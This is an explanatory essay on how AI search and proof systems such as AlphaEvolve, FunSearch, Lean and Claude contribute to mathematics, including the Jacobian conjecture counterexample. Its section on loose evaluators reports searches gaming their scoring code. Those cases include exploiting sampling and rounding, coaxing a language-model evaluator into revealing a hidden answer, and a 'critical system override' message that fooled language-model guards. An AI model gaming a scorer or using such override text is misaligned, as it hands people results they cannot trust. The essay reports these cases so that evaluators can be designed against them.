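# AI search and human verification in mathematics: which decisions stay with people

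## The tasks in a mathematical discovery and who can do them

Mathematicians now use AI systems to look for examples, formulas and algorithms, and to write and check proofs. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had already used a computer in their proof that four colours are enough for any flat map. They devised the strategy, and the computer worked through the huge but finite list of cases. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), programs of that era proposed no new ideas and only computed faster than people. Today's systems, most of which rest on large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), do supply ideas. They can produce possible answers faster than anyone can read them, so mathematicians have had to ask which parts of their work they can hand over and which they want to keep. Other fields face the same question,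 and mathematics is a good place to study it because its standards for checking an answer are strict.

A discovery takes at least seven tasks, which tend to run in a loop more than in a straight line:

1. Choosing a question that is worth the effort.
2. Stating it exactly, so that everyone agrees on what would count as an answer.
3. Searching for candidates. A candidate is an object, formula or argument that a search proposes and that nobody has yet accepted as correct.
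4. Checking the candidates.
5. Proving the general claim, when the answer has to cover more cases than anyone can go through one by one.
6. Explaining the result so that other people can follow it and use it.
7. Deciding whether to accept the result, and whether to release it.

Authors divide the work differently. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) has three stages: discovery, proof and refutation. Liu has six, from discovery to applications. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) starts with a single arrow from open problems to solutions, then adds verification, exposition, acceptance by other mathematicians, and the slow work of fitting a result into the textbooks. None of them gives the exact statement of the problem its own stage. It should have one, because a computer can correctly answer a carelessly worded question without giving the result people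 wanted. For example, a program asked for a divisor of 8,051 can correctly answer 1, even if the person wanted a factor other than 1 or 8,051.

### Finding and checking

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes more work than checking them. The obvious method is to divide 8,051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Someone who is given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication.

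That multiplication is the same whether the colleague divided by 23 primes, guessed, or noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which gives (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Nobody has to trust her or understand her method. An unreliable search can therefore give reliable answers, as long as someone can check them like this.

The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate, which is data that makes an answer much easier to check than it was to find. The saving is small for a four-digit number like their product, 8051. For a number several hundred digits long, a computer can still multiply two proposed factors almost instantly, but finding them by dividing by one prime after another could take longer than the age of the universe.

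The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* describes a university that has places in its housing for 100 of the 400 students who want rooms, and a list from the Dean of pairs who must not both get in. A clerk can check a proposed selection in an afternoon or so by comparing its 4,950 pairs with the list. Making a selection from scratch by brute force looks hopeless, because there are more ways to choose 100 students from 400 than there are atoms in the known universe.

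With the methods people have now, there is a clear gap between finding answers and checking them, but a clever method might still close it. Whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly is the P versus NP question, open since 1971. Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that most researchers believe, without a proof, that the answer is no. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his own confidence at 96% on 24 November in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

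### When the claim is that nothing exists

The next odd number, 8,053, is prime, meaning that no two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give it. A checker can confirm this by dividing it by each of the 24 primes up to 89 and getting a remainder every time. Larger primes don't need testing, because a factor above the square root would have a partner below it. No single pair of numbers can prove that 8,053 is prime, so the evidence here is the whole search, and checking it takes as much work as doing it.

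Sometimes theory provides another way to check. Primes have a different kind of certificate, which for 8,053 consists of the prime factors of 8,052 (2, 3, 11 and 61) and a number whose successive powers, when divided by 8,053, leave every remainder from 1 to 8,052 before repeating. Such a number exists only if 8,053 is prime, and using those factors, five calculations of powers are enough to confirm that it has this property. This saves nothing over 24 divisions for 8,053, but for a prime with hundreds of digits it replaces a search too long to carry out with a short computation.

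In the dormitory problem, a true claim that no acceptable selection of 100 students exists sometimes has a short certificate. If the 400 students can be divided into 99 groups, with everyone in each group incompatible with everyone else in it, then a selection can include at most one student per group, so at most 99 in total. The grouping is a short certificate that a clerk could check. But for some lists of incompatible pairs, neither an acceptable selection nor such a grouping exists. Nobody has found a type of short certificate that covers every case, and most specialists expect that there is none.

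Many theorems make a claim about infinitely many objects, which cannot all be checked one by one, even in principle. A single counterexample can refute such a claim and may be easy to check, as with the explicit formula that disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra in July 2026. Establishing the claim takes a proof. A proof is also a certificate, because following one usually takes less work than finding it, but it may not be short. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes checking a candidate solution as "comparatively rapid" in many advanced areas. That is true of factors and dormitory lists but less true of a proof several hundred pages long. Liu lists the difficulty of confirming that a long proof is fully correct among the differences between research and competition problems.

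### Programs that check

Two kinds of program can do some of this checking. The first, an evaluator, scores candidates while a search is running. In the dormitory problem, it could count the incompatible pairs in each proposed selection, and the search would try to reduce that count to zero. Liu finds that systems in which a model proposes candidates and a program scores them work best when the goal is a number that a computer can calculate.

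A written proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, meant for human readers. It skips steps that an expert can fill in, so its readers have to judge whether the gaps are harmless. A formal proof gives every step in a language that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes this checking as going all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The theorem itself must also be written in that language, and this version of it is called the formal statement.

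A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean is the one mathematicians use most. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems, so a new proof can use standard facts already proved there.

A proof assistant uses a small core program, the kernel, to accept or reject each formal proof. A great deal of other software around the kernel helps people write proofs. The Lean reference manual explains that bugs in the proof-writing automation do not threaten soundness, the property that a checker never accepts a false claim, because whatever the automation produces must still pass the kernel. The earlier example of 83 and 97 has the same arrangement. The kernel's check does not depend on where a proof came from, so a proof by an erratic AI system goes through the same check as one by a careful professor.

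### What AI systems could do by December 2026

By late 2026, AI systems did much more than search. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". Liu's dated list of results runs from school olympiad problems in July 2025 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and Aaronson reports that formal proofs in Lean came with them. AI systems also referee. In Rethlas, an open-source system that Liu describes, one AI agent writes a proof and another, which has not seen the first one's reasoning, lists errors and gaps. They repeat this until the list is empty. Hales says that autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language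 by AI, is now practical. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took people about 20 years of work, whereas Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Claude has also written a new kernel for Lean and a formal proof that the kernel is consistent, under what de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, calls heavy supervision by a human developer.

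The division of tasks between people and machines still varies from project to project. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to prove that an optimisation method from 1983 always settles on an answer. ChatGPT kept giving him wrong proofs that contained useful steps. He checked each one and fed the sound parts back, and had a simplified case after about 12 hours of work and the full result a few days later. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Thirteen months later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. In an account quoted by Aaronson, they said that AI generated the main ideas entirely and that they then verified, simplified and clarified them. Ryu's checking was therefore part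 of the search, while theirs began after the main ideas were in place.

Another case in Quanta Magazine is harder to match to the list of tasks. Five mathematicians wanted to find permutations with the largest possible d-invariant, and a colleague at Google DeepMind spent a night running the problem through AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs and improves them by trial. It returned about 50 lines of code. The mathematicians read the code and saw that it shrank to about five lines when the number of shuffled items was a power of 2. Behind those five lines they found enormous higher-dimensional cubes, which nobody had asked for. People chose the question and the machine did the searching, but the discovery came from someone noticing that the program answered a more interesting question than the one they had posed.

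### Consequential decisions

A consequential decision is one that other people will rely on and that is difficult to reverse, such as declaring a famous problem solved or releasing a result. Dropping one of ten thousand candidates in the middle of a search usually isn't consequential, because the program can produce it again. The definition doesn't depend on how hard the task itself is, so it includes posting a finished paper, which takes a minute, but can exclude writing a very hard formal proof.

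Even if a machine does all the rest well, mathematicians might still want to keep such a decision for themselves, and some of their reasons are stronger than others.

One reason to leave decisions to people is that they have better judgement about what matters. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) predicts that choosing problems and telling significant theorems from correct but dull ones will become more central to a mathematician's job. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the community's taste and experience, not AI, settle what is deep or interesting. This is plausible as a description of 2026, but it is a weaker reason for leaving decisions to people permanently. It depends partly on machines remaining worse at such judgements, and they are no longer worse at most of the other tasks on the list.

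A stronger reason is that the decision covers more than the check does. In January 2026, AI systems produced proofs of several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with formal versions in Lean. One of them, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the mathematical olympiad. Announcing that an open problem had been solved would have been wrong even if the proof was sound, and Lean's kernel does not check whether a result is new.

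Another task is taking responsibility for the result. The Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations from June 2026 endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, holds that credit and responsibility for a result belong to people and that mathematicians should not give them to automated systems. Someone has to answer questions about a claim, correct it and bear the embarrassment if it fails. This would be true even if the machine never made mistakes. But whoever puts their name to a result needs some basis for doing so, and it becomes more tempting to sign without one as the machine improves.

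Tao writes that other mathematicians accept a result by digesting it and building on it, a process that "cannot be optimized purely by the authors and their tools". Even if an author has a better prover, other mathematicians still have to digest the result themselves.

These tasks take time from people who have little to spare. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 47,127 mathematics listings on the preprint server arXiv between January and August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. Their evidence is consistent with AI playing a large part in the rise, though they cannot attribute all of it to AI. If people insisted on carrying out all seven tasks for every result, the backlog of results waiting for them would grow. Human decisions are much easier to justify for the few results that other people will build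 on.

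## How an AI search produces candidates, and how it exploits a weak evaluator

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system whose code led five mathematicians to unexpected hypercubes, runs an evolutionary search. It keeps a collection of programs, has a language model write altered copies of the better ones, and scores what each copy produces.

An older method, local search, helps explain why an AI search works on programs. Suppose someone wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible, but with no triangles and no loops of four links. A local search starts from a random network and adds or removes one link at a time. It keeps the changes that raise a score, such as the number of links minus a penalty for every triangle and four-link loop. Eventually it reaches a network that no single change improves, and it stops there even if far better networks exist.

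AlphaEvolve changes a program that builds networks instead of changing the networks directly. The best network on 50 points is very regular, so a short program can describe it. Most of the messy networks that trap a local search have no short description. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues suggest in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025) that this is why a search among programs can avoid the messy ones.

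### The search loop

```
programs = [a simple first program]           # a person writes it
repeat until the budget runs out:             # a person sets the budget
    parents = some of the best programs so far
    child   = the model's rewrite of parents  # a person adds advice
    object  = whatever child builds           # a person sets a time limit
    score   = evaluator(object)               # a person writes the evaluator
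    add child and its score to programs
return the best object found                  # a person interprets it
```

In the network example, the evaluator would count the links and subtract the penalties. The evaluator is usually ordinary code that always gives the same network the same score. The first program can be very poor, because the loop only needs a starting point to improve. The advice goes into the model's prompt and can be as general as "look for symmetry". Once the loop is running, nobody has to look at the candidates.

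A call to a language model takes far more computation than scoring one network. In what Georgiev and colleagues call "search mode", AlphaEvolve therefore evolves programs that do their own searching. Each program gets the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it, so a single call can lead to millions of candidates. In "generalizer mode", a program must build an object of any requested size, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. This is harder, but the best program may contain a pattern that people can read and then try to prove.

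### FunSearch and the cap set problem

AlphaEvolve's predecessor was FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in December 2023. Its best-known result concerns the cap set problem, familiar from the card game SET. Each card has four features, each with three possible values. Three cards make a "set" if, for every feature, they are all alike or all different. The problem is to find the largest number of cards someone can lay out without any three making a set. With the full 81-card deck, the answer is 20.

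With eight features there are 6,561 possible cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496. FunSearch found one with 512. Any two cards determine the one card that would complete a set with them, so a computer can verify the new collection by checking that none of its 130,816 pairs has its third card in the collection. This proves that 512 is possible, but not that it is the maximum.

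FunSearch rewrote a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needed millions of samples from small language models. Its evaluator had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples, and its evaluators can run for hours on many processors.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some of them already solved. They restated most of the problems as a search for an object that maximizes or minimizes some number. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. They also reported their failures, including problems they had tried only briefly. This makes the study more informative than most success stories about AI in mathematics, which Tao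 described to Quanta Magazine as scattered "among a big sea of unreported failures".

By Quanta's count, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. In 11 dimensions, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, one more than the previous record. It fitted 11 unit cubes into a larger cube with sides of about 2.895, compared with the previous best of 2.912. On a 64 × 64 grid, it found 112 points with no three forming an isosceles triangle, which an earlier team had sought for many months. Some of the records were soon beaten. In a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from about 1.1447 to 1.1584, and other researchers then reached 1.1731 with methods closer to the older ones.

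The 36 matches are harder to interpret, because a language model may be reproducing an answer from its training data. For several classical inequalities, AlphaEvolve produced the right kind of function within an attempt or two, which Georgiev and colleagues attributed to the model recognising the problem. They sometimes hid the problem to make it harder to recognise. In an experiment about how common prime numbers are, they asked only for a function that maximised a hidden score related to number theory. AlphaEvolve still found the right kind of function, but its bound of 0.938 fell short of the 0.9926 that James Joseph Sylvester obtained in the nineteenth century.

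Advice also made a large difference. One task was to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running total of every second term, every third term and so on stays between −2 and 2. Without help, AlphaEvolve reached about 200 terms before progress slowed. After a hint about what kind of sequence to try, it reached 380 in the same time, though the longest possible sequence has 1,160. In the reported experiments, AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem wrote the prompts. The 23 improvements therefore reflect the work of four strong mathematicians as well as the system.

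The finite-field Kakeya problem went furthest towards a finished theorem. Take a prime number p and a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, in which a line that leaves through one face comes back in through the opposite one. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to build one from as few points as possible. The authors used generalizer mode and averaged the scores over many large primes. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction that needs at most

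p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 13, this is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. The best earlier result had the same first two terms plus an unspecified error of up to some multiple of p, so the improvement is small.

The authors gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived a formula for the size of the set and a proof. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, and a third system, AlphaProof, formalized the proof in Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the authors checked the proof by hand. They also noticed that, after a trivial change of coordinates, the new set matched a published one outside a single three-dimensional slice, although they had not explicitly given AlphaEvolve that paper.

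### How searches exploit loose evaluators

An evolutionary search keeps programs whose output scores well. If the evaluator mistakenly gives a useless object a high score, the program that built it becomes a parent, and its descendants produce more objects of the same kind. Many attempts and a rule for keeping the best are enough to cause this, without any intention to cheat. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon" and describe several cases.

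In the first problem the researchers tried with AlphaEvolve, they wanted a function that gave certain integrals large values. Their evaluator estimated the integrals from the function's values at a limited number of points, and AlphaEvolve always ended up with a wildly irregular function that exploited this estimate to get an impossibly high score. As a simpler example, suppose someone estimates the average height of a curve by measuring it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A curve with a narrow spike at each of those points and nothing in between will seem very high, although its true average is almost zero.

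To fix this, they recommend allowing only step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. The values at the measured points then determine the whole function, and the integral becomes a finite sum. They applied this to several related problems, and AlphaEvolve improved the previous bounds on all of them.

Rounding causes similar trouble because computers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, so an evaluator cannot always tell whether two objects touch or only nearly touch. One of the 67 problems asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width, each touching all the others. To stop AlphaEvolve from exploiting rounding errors with nearly parallel cylinders, the researchers required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides 50 times the width of a cylinder. AlphaEvolve then reduced the total error for seven cylinders to about 10⁻²³ in two hours, but it never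 got below 0.003 for eight. The error for seven is not zero, but it is small enough for known techniques to prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

A more thorough repair is to avoid rounding altogether. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, the authors wrote a fast evaluator they call leaky, which uses ordinary rounded numbers, and a slower one that uses exact fractions. Another option is interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with a range that is certain to contain the true value. The computer might store √2 as "between 1.41421356 and 1.41421357" and accept a claim only if it holds for the whole range. For a problem about evenly spread points on a sphere, the authors accepted any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸. They call the results solution candidates and suggest using interval arithmetic software to certify that exact solutions exist nearby.

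An exact check can require a narrower version of the problem. In a problem about how often a set of points can lie on a set of lines, calculations with rounded numbers cannot establish whether a point is exactly on a line. The researchers therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slopes and intercepts were fractions. This made the check reliable, but some arrangements cannot meet these restrictions, so the search could never find them.

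In another case, the arithmetic was right but the score was wrong. The problem was to find the fewest triangles a large network can have for a given number of links. Alexander Razborov had already worked out the exact answer, which is a curve. AlphaEvolve had to choose 100 networks, each plotted as a point, so that the area under the straight lines joining the points was as small as possible. But the true curve is made of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on the same arc passes below it, through combinations of links and triangles that no network can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to exploit this, and its area came out smaller than the area under the true curve.

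The authors fixed the score using two facts: removing links never adds triangles, and adding links raises the density of triangles by at most three times the increase in the density of links. They drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to its right. The area below all these lines is never smaller than the true area, and with this score AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

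Evaluators that contained language models were the easiest to exploit. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by putting questions to a cheap language model that had been given the function. The best programs found wordings that made the model reveal it. The researchers then restricted the answers to "yes" and "no", treating any other reply as "yes", but the model still often answered incorrectly.

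In a second experiment, cheap models played three guards in a logic puzzle with a top prize of $110. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would win every time with perfectly logical guards, but these questions earned only $83 on average because the models could not follow them reliably. After many rewordings, it reached the full $110 with a message that announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth. The evaluator gave this message a perfect score, although the message would not work on the guards in the puzzle.

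### Writing the evaluator means deciding what counts as an answer

Razborov had already proved the best possible answer, so the authors could tell that the triangle score was wrong. On an open problem, nobody knows the limit. An absurdly high score would still look suspicious, but a false improvement in the third decimal place could pass for a new record. Trying an evaluator on solved problems first, as the authors did with the classical inequalities, offers some protection, but it cannot rule out a loophole that appears only in the new problem.

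A surprising score can also come from a mistake in people's reasoning. In a problem about polynomials, researchers thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made a certain inequality true, and they asked AlphaEvolve to rule out all the others. It ruled out fewer than they expected, and they could not tell from the score alone whether the search, the evaluator or their own analysis was at fault. When they looked at its best polynomials, they realised that they had overlooked the consequences of one of their own conditions, that the zeros of each polynomial must add up to zero. They then proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

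An evaluator can also be correct but test less than its author wants. One test of AlphaEvolve used a question from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad about covering an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The prompt specified a method that worked for every n, but the evaluator scored only values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all perfect squares, but its results on other sizes were inconsistent. For the competition grid, where n is 2,025, the best tiling uses 2,112 tiles and an easy one uses 4,048.

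An evaluator can also mislead if it tests only relatively small cases. In a problem about the sums and products of numbers in a set, AlphaEvolve found examples that slightly beat the expected growth rate when the prime number involved was around a billion. The researchers examined the construction and concluded that the advantage came from the relatively small sizes and would become negligible for larger ones. The calculations were correct but did not support a claim about the long-run growth rate.

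Li (2026) argues in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that when a candidate from an AI search passes a programmed test, this supports only the claim that it meets the stated constraints. Someone still has to choose those constraints, including which errors are small enough to ignore and which sizes to test. These choices are mathematical judgements, even when they take only a few lines of code. They matter more as the search becomes more powerful, because a better search is more likely to find any gap they leave.

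### HorizonMath

Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, had to make such choices for a whole collection of problems. Their benchmark, HorizonMath, has 113 problems, of which ten have known solutions and the other 103 were unsolved when they collected them. A program can check a proposed answer to any of them. There are three kinds of task:

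- Find an exact formula for a number that is known only as a decimal. A candidate must agree with the known value to 20 digits, or to as many as are available.
- Build an object that beats the best published one.
- Find an object that may not exist, such as three 10 × 10 Latin squares (grids with each of ten symbols once in every row and column) that are mutually orthogonal. This means that when any two of them are laid on top of each other, all 100 possible pairs of symbols appear.

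The first kind needs the most careful rules. One problem asks for an exact formula for an integral that is about 1.77425. A program that calculates the integral numerically can produce any number of correct digits without finding an exact formula. Wang and colleagues therefore accept only finite expressions made from an approved list of numbers and functions. They forbid numerical integration, infinite series and decimals typed in by hand. The prompts show at most five significant figures, which makes it harder to fit a formula to the number.

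Another language model enforces these rules. It flagged 50 numerically correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and 43 from the older GPT-5.4 Pro. Without this check, the scores would have been several times higher. The paper acknowledges that the checking model can miss loopholes or reject valid answers. Because it is part of the evaluator, it could have the same weakness as the guards in the logic puzzle.

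The best score was 13 out of 113, by GPT-5.6 Sol at its "Max" setting. It solved seven of the ten problems with known solutions and six of the 103 unsolved ones. The Codex version solved ten problems in total, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved eight. None of the other six models solved more than three, and they solved only problems with known solutions. Each model generally had one attempt per problem. OpenAI and other companies have since released stronger models, so 13 probably understates what AI could do by December 2026.

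Specialists have checked all six new results. Two improve on published bounds and four are exact formulas. The formula for the integral is

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. It agrees with the integral to 140 digits, and the paper also sketches a derivation. Where there is only numerical agreement, Wang and colleagues recommend treating a formula as a strong conjecture until someone proves it.

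### What this kind of search cannot reach

The method needs an object that a program can score, and many mathematical claims do not provide one. In 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one is between 593 and 868. A better arrangement can raise the lower bound, but reducing the upper bound takes a proof about every possible arrangement. Georgiev and colleagues had no way to use AlphaEvolve for upper bounds of this kind. For a similar reason, HorizonMath leaves out problems whose answer is a proof.

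When an AI search finds no counterexample to a conjecture, this is only weak evidence that the conjecture is true. AlphaEvolve looked for counterexamples to several well-known conjectures and found none, but on other problems it missed constructions that people already knew. A failed search can still help mathematicians decide what to try next. In a statement published by Google DeepMind (2026), Tao says that quick tests for counterexamples improve mathematicians' intuition and make rigorous proofs easier to find.

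The search also works best when the score distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt. In the cylinder problem, counting the pairs that touch would have scored a tiny gap the same as a huge one. Scoring the distances instead made the search faster and more successful. Some questions have no useful measure of closeness, so an evolutionary search has little to select on and may do no better than guessing.

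Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve worked best on problems that were already within reach but would take a long time to solve because the right combination of standard ideas was hard to find. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Their judgement was about evolutionary search in 2025, not AI in general. Many of the major results of 2026 came from models that write whole arguments, and no simple score can show whether an argument is correct.

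## From a candidate to a theorem: when a direct check is enough and when a proof is needed

Anyone can confirm some candidates with a short calculation. Others pass every test that people try but still need a proof of the general claim. Anthropic's Claude produced a well-known example of each in 2026. The first is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and the second is a rule for drawing loops through a grid, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth wanted for a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*.

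### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a few numbers and returns just as many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one map turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²), and another undoes it by turning (x, y) into (x, y − x²). The Jacobian determinant of a map is the factor by which it multiplies tiny areas or volumes around a point, with a minus sign if it also mirrors them. In the example, it is 1 everywhere. Where the determinant is not zero, the map doesn't flatten these areas or volumes, so different points that are close enough together have different images.

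If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, its Jacobian determinant must be the same non-zero number everywhere. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether the reverse holds. The Jacobian conjecture says that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the conjecture is false in three dimensions. His post on X supplied the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Akhil Mathew had prompted the question, and the model Claude Fable 5 had done work leading to the map. It turns (x, y, z) into (a, b, c), where

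```
a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

Three different points have the same image under this map:

| x | y | z | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3/2 | 13/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3/2 | 13/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |

At the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. This gives

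- a = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- b = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- c = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points, which no function can do. So the map has no inverse, polynomial or otherwise.

It remains to calculate the determinant. The direct way is to work out nine derivatives and combine them, which takes a page of algebra by hand or a moment on a computer. A shorter way comes from Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, who splits the map into simple steps. When one map follows another, their determinants multiply. Write u for 1 + xy, g for 2 − 3xy − x²z, and w for gu. Then c = gx, and some algebra shows that bc and ac² depend only on g and w:

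```
bc  = P,  where P = −3w² + 4w + 2g
ac² = Q,  where Q = −w³ + w² + gw
```

| Step | Determinant |
|---|---|
| from (x, y, z) to (x, g, u) | x³ |
| from (x, g, u) to (x, g, w) | g |
| from (x, g, w) to (c, P, Q) | 2g² |
| from (c, P, Q) to (c, P/c, Q/c²) | 1/c³ |

Only the third step takes any work. Its determinant is g times

2(−3w² + 2w + g) − w(−6w + 4),

and everything in this expression cancels except 2g. Since c³ = g³x³, the four determinants multiply to exactly 2. The last step gives the outputs in the order c, b, a, and swapping the first and last changes the sign, so the determinant of Alpöge's map is −2. The argument divides by c and so leaves out the points where c is zero. But the determinant is itself a polynomial, and a polynomial that equals −2 everywhere off a surface must also equal −2 on it.

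### Why this calculation settles the matter

As with the factors 83 and 97, we can check the candidate without knowing how it was found. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, recalls that when a former student emailed him the map, it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found it. He could still check the map, as could a student who knows partial derivatives.

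Independent checks appeared within a day. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, wrote a formal proof in Isabelle, another proof assistant. They also confirmed that the example works in every higher dimension, because adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged affects neither the determinant nor the shared image. They made no claim about two dimensions, where the conjecture was still open when Gao revised his paper on 4 November, although it holds for all maps of degree up to 100.

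One half of the calculation is to show that the determinant is −2 for every x, y and z. There are infinitely many such points, so nobody can try them all. Expanding the determinant as a polynomial makes the check finite, because it is then enough to confirm that the constant term is −2 and every other coefficient is zero.

Testing enough points would also work here. The highest powers in a, b and c limit the determinant to degree 14, and if a polynomial of that degree equals −2 at every point of a 15 × 15 × 15 grid, it equals −2 everywhere. These 3,375 tests would amount to a proof because a theorem about polynomials establishes how many tests are enough. For many other claims, no such theorem is known.

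### What the explanation added

The check showed that the example was correct, but it still looked like an extraordinary coincidence. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, a 21 July post on his blog What's new, Tao (2026) points out that, by a crude estimate, the determinant of a degree-seven map could have degree 18. About 1,300 equations must hold for all the determinant's non-constant terms to vanish, but the map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients in total to adjust. He concludes that a brute-force search was unlikely to find such a map.

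Tao's explanation starts by multiplying a linear expression L and a quadratic expression Q, both in the variables p and q, to get a cubic. L has two coefficients and Q has three. He imposes two conditions on these five numbers. The first sets a quantity called the resultant to 1. The resultant is zero exactly when L and Q have a common factor, so this condition rules out common factors. The second sets the cubic's p²q coefficient to 1. Under these conditions, multiplication maps three free numbers to the cubic's three remaining coefficients.

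Apart from trivial changes of variable, this is Alpöge's map. Each input (x, y, z) stands for a pair L and Q, with L = xp + (1 + xy)q, and the outputs give the other three coefficients of the cubic. The output (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for

p²q − q³/4 = q (p − q/2) (p + q/2).

Any of the three factors can serve as L, up to a constant multiple, and the other two then make up Q. L is q at the first point in the table above, p − q/2 at the second, and −(p + q/2) at the third. The three points with the same image therefore correspond to the three choices of factor for L.

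The condition on the resultant explains the determinant. Since L and Q have no common factor, a small change to the cubic moves its factors only slightly, and we can still tell which one belonged to L. Nearby inputs therefore give different outputs. For a polynomial map over the complex numbers, this means the determinant must be a non-zero constant.

A map can be three-to-one and still never bring two nearby inputs together. The function x² has two inputs for most outputs, but they merge at zero, where its derivative vanishes. In Alpöge's map, the inputs do not merge. Gao finds that an output can have three inputs, one or none. When two factors of the cubic become equal, neither can serve as L, because Q would contain the other. As the cubic approaches that state, the two corresponding inputs go to infinity.

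The pairs L and Q that satisfy both conditions form a curved three-dimensional space inside a five-dimensional one, and the counterexample requires that curved space to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. There are essentially three kinds of second condition, and only one of them meets this requirement. Tao confirmed this by calculation, but wrote that he did not have a "completely satisfactory geometric explanation".

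Others used the structure to find more counterexamples. On 20 July, Gallagher published a family in which a typical output has d inputs, for any d from 3 upwards. Three days later, David Speyer gave a geometric account using the tangent lines of a curve. Two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it. For the curve behind Alpöge's map, three tangents pass through a typical point of the plane, one for each input. Gao extended this picture, with help from Claude Fable 5 on the proofs, and built maps in four and five dimensions. He proved that several of them are not just lower-dimensional examples with an unchanged coordinate added.

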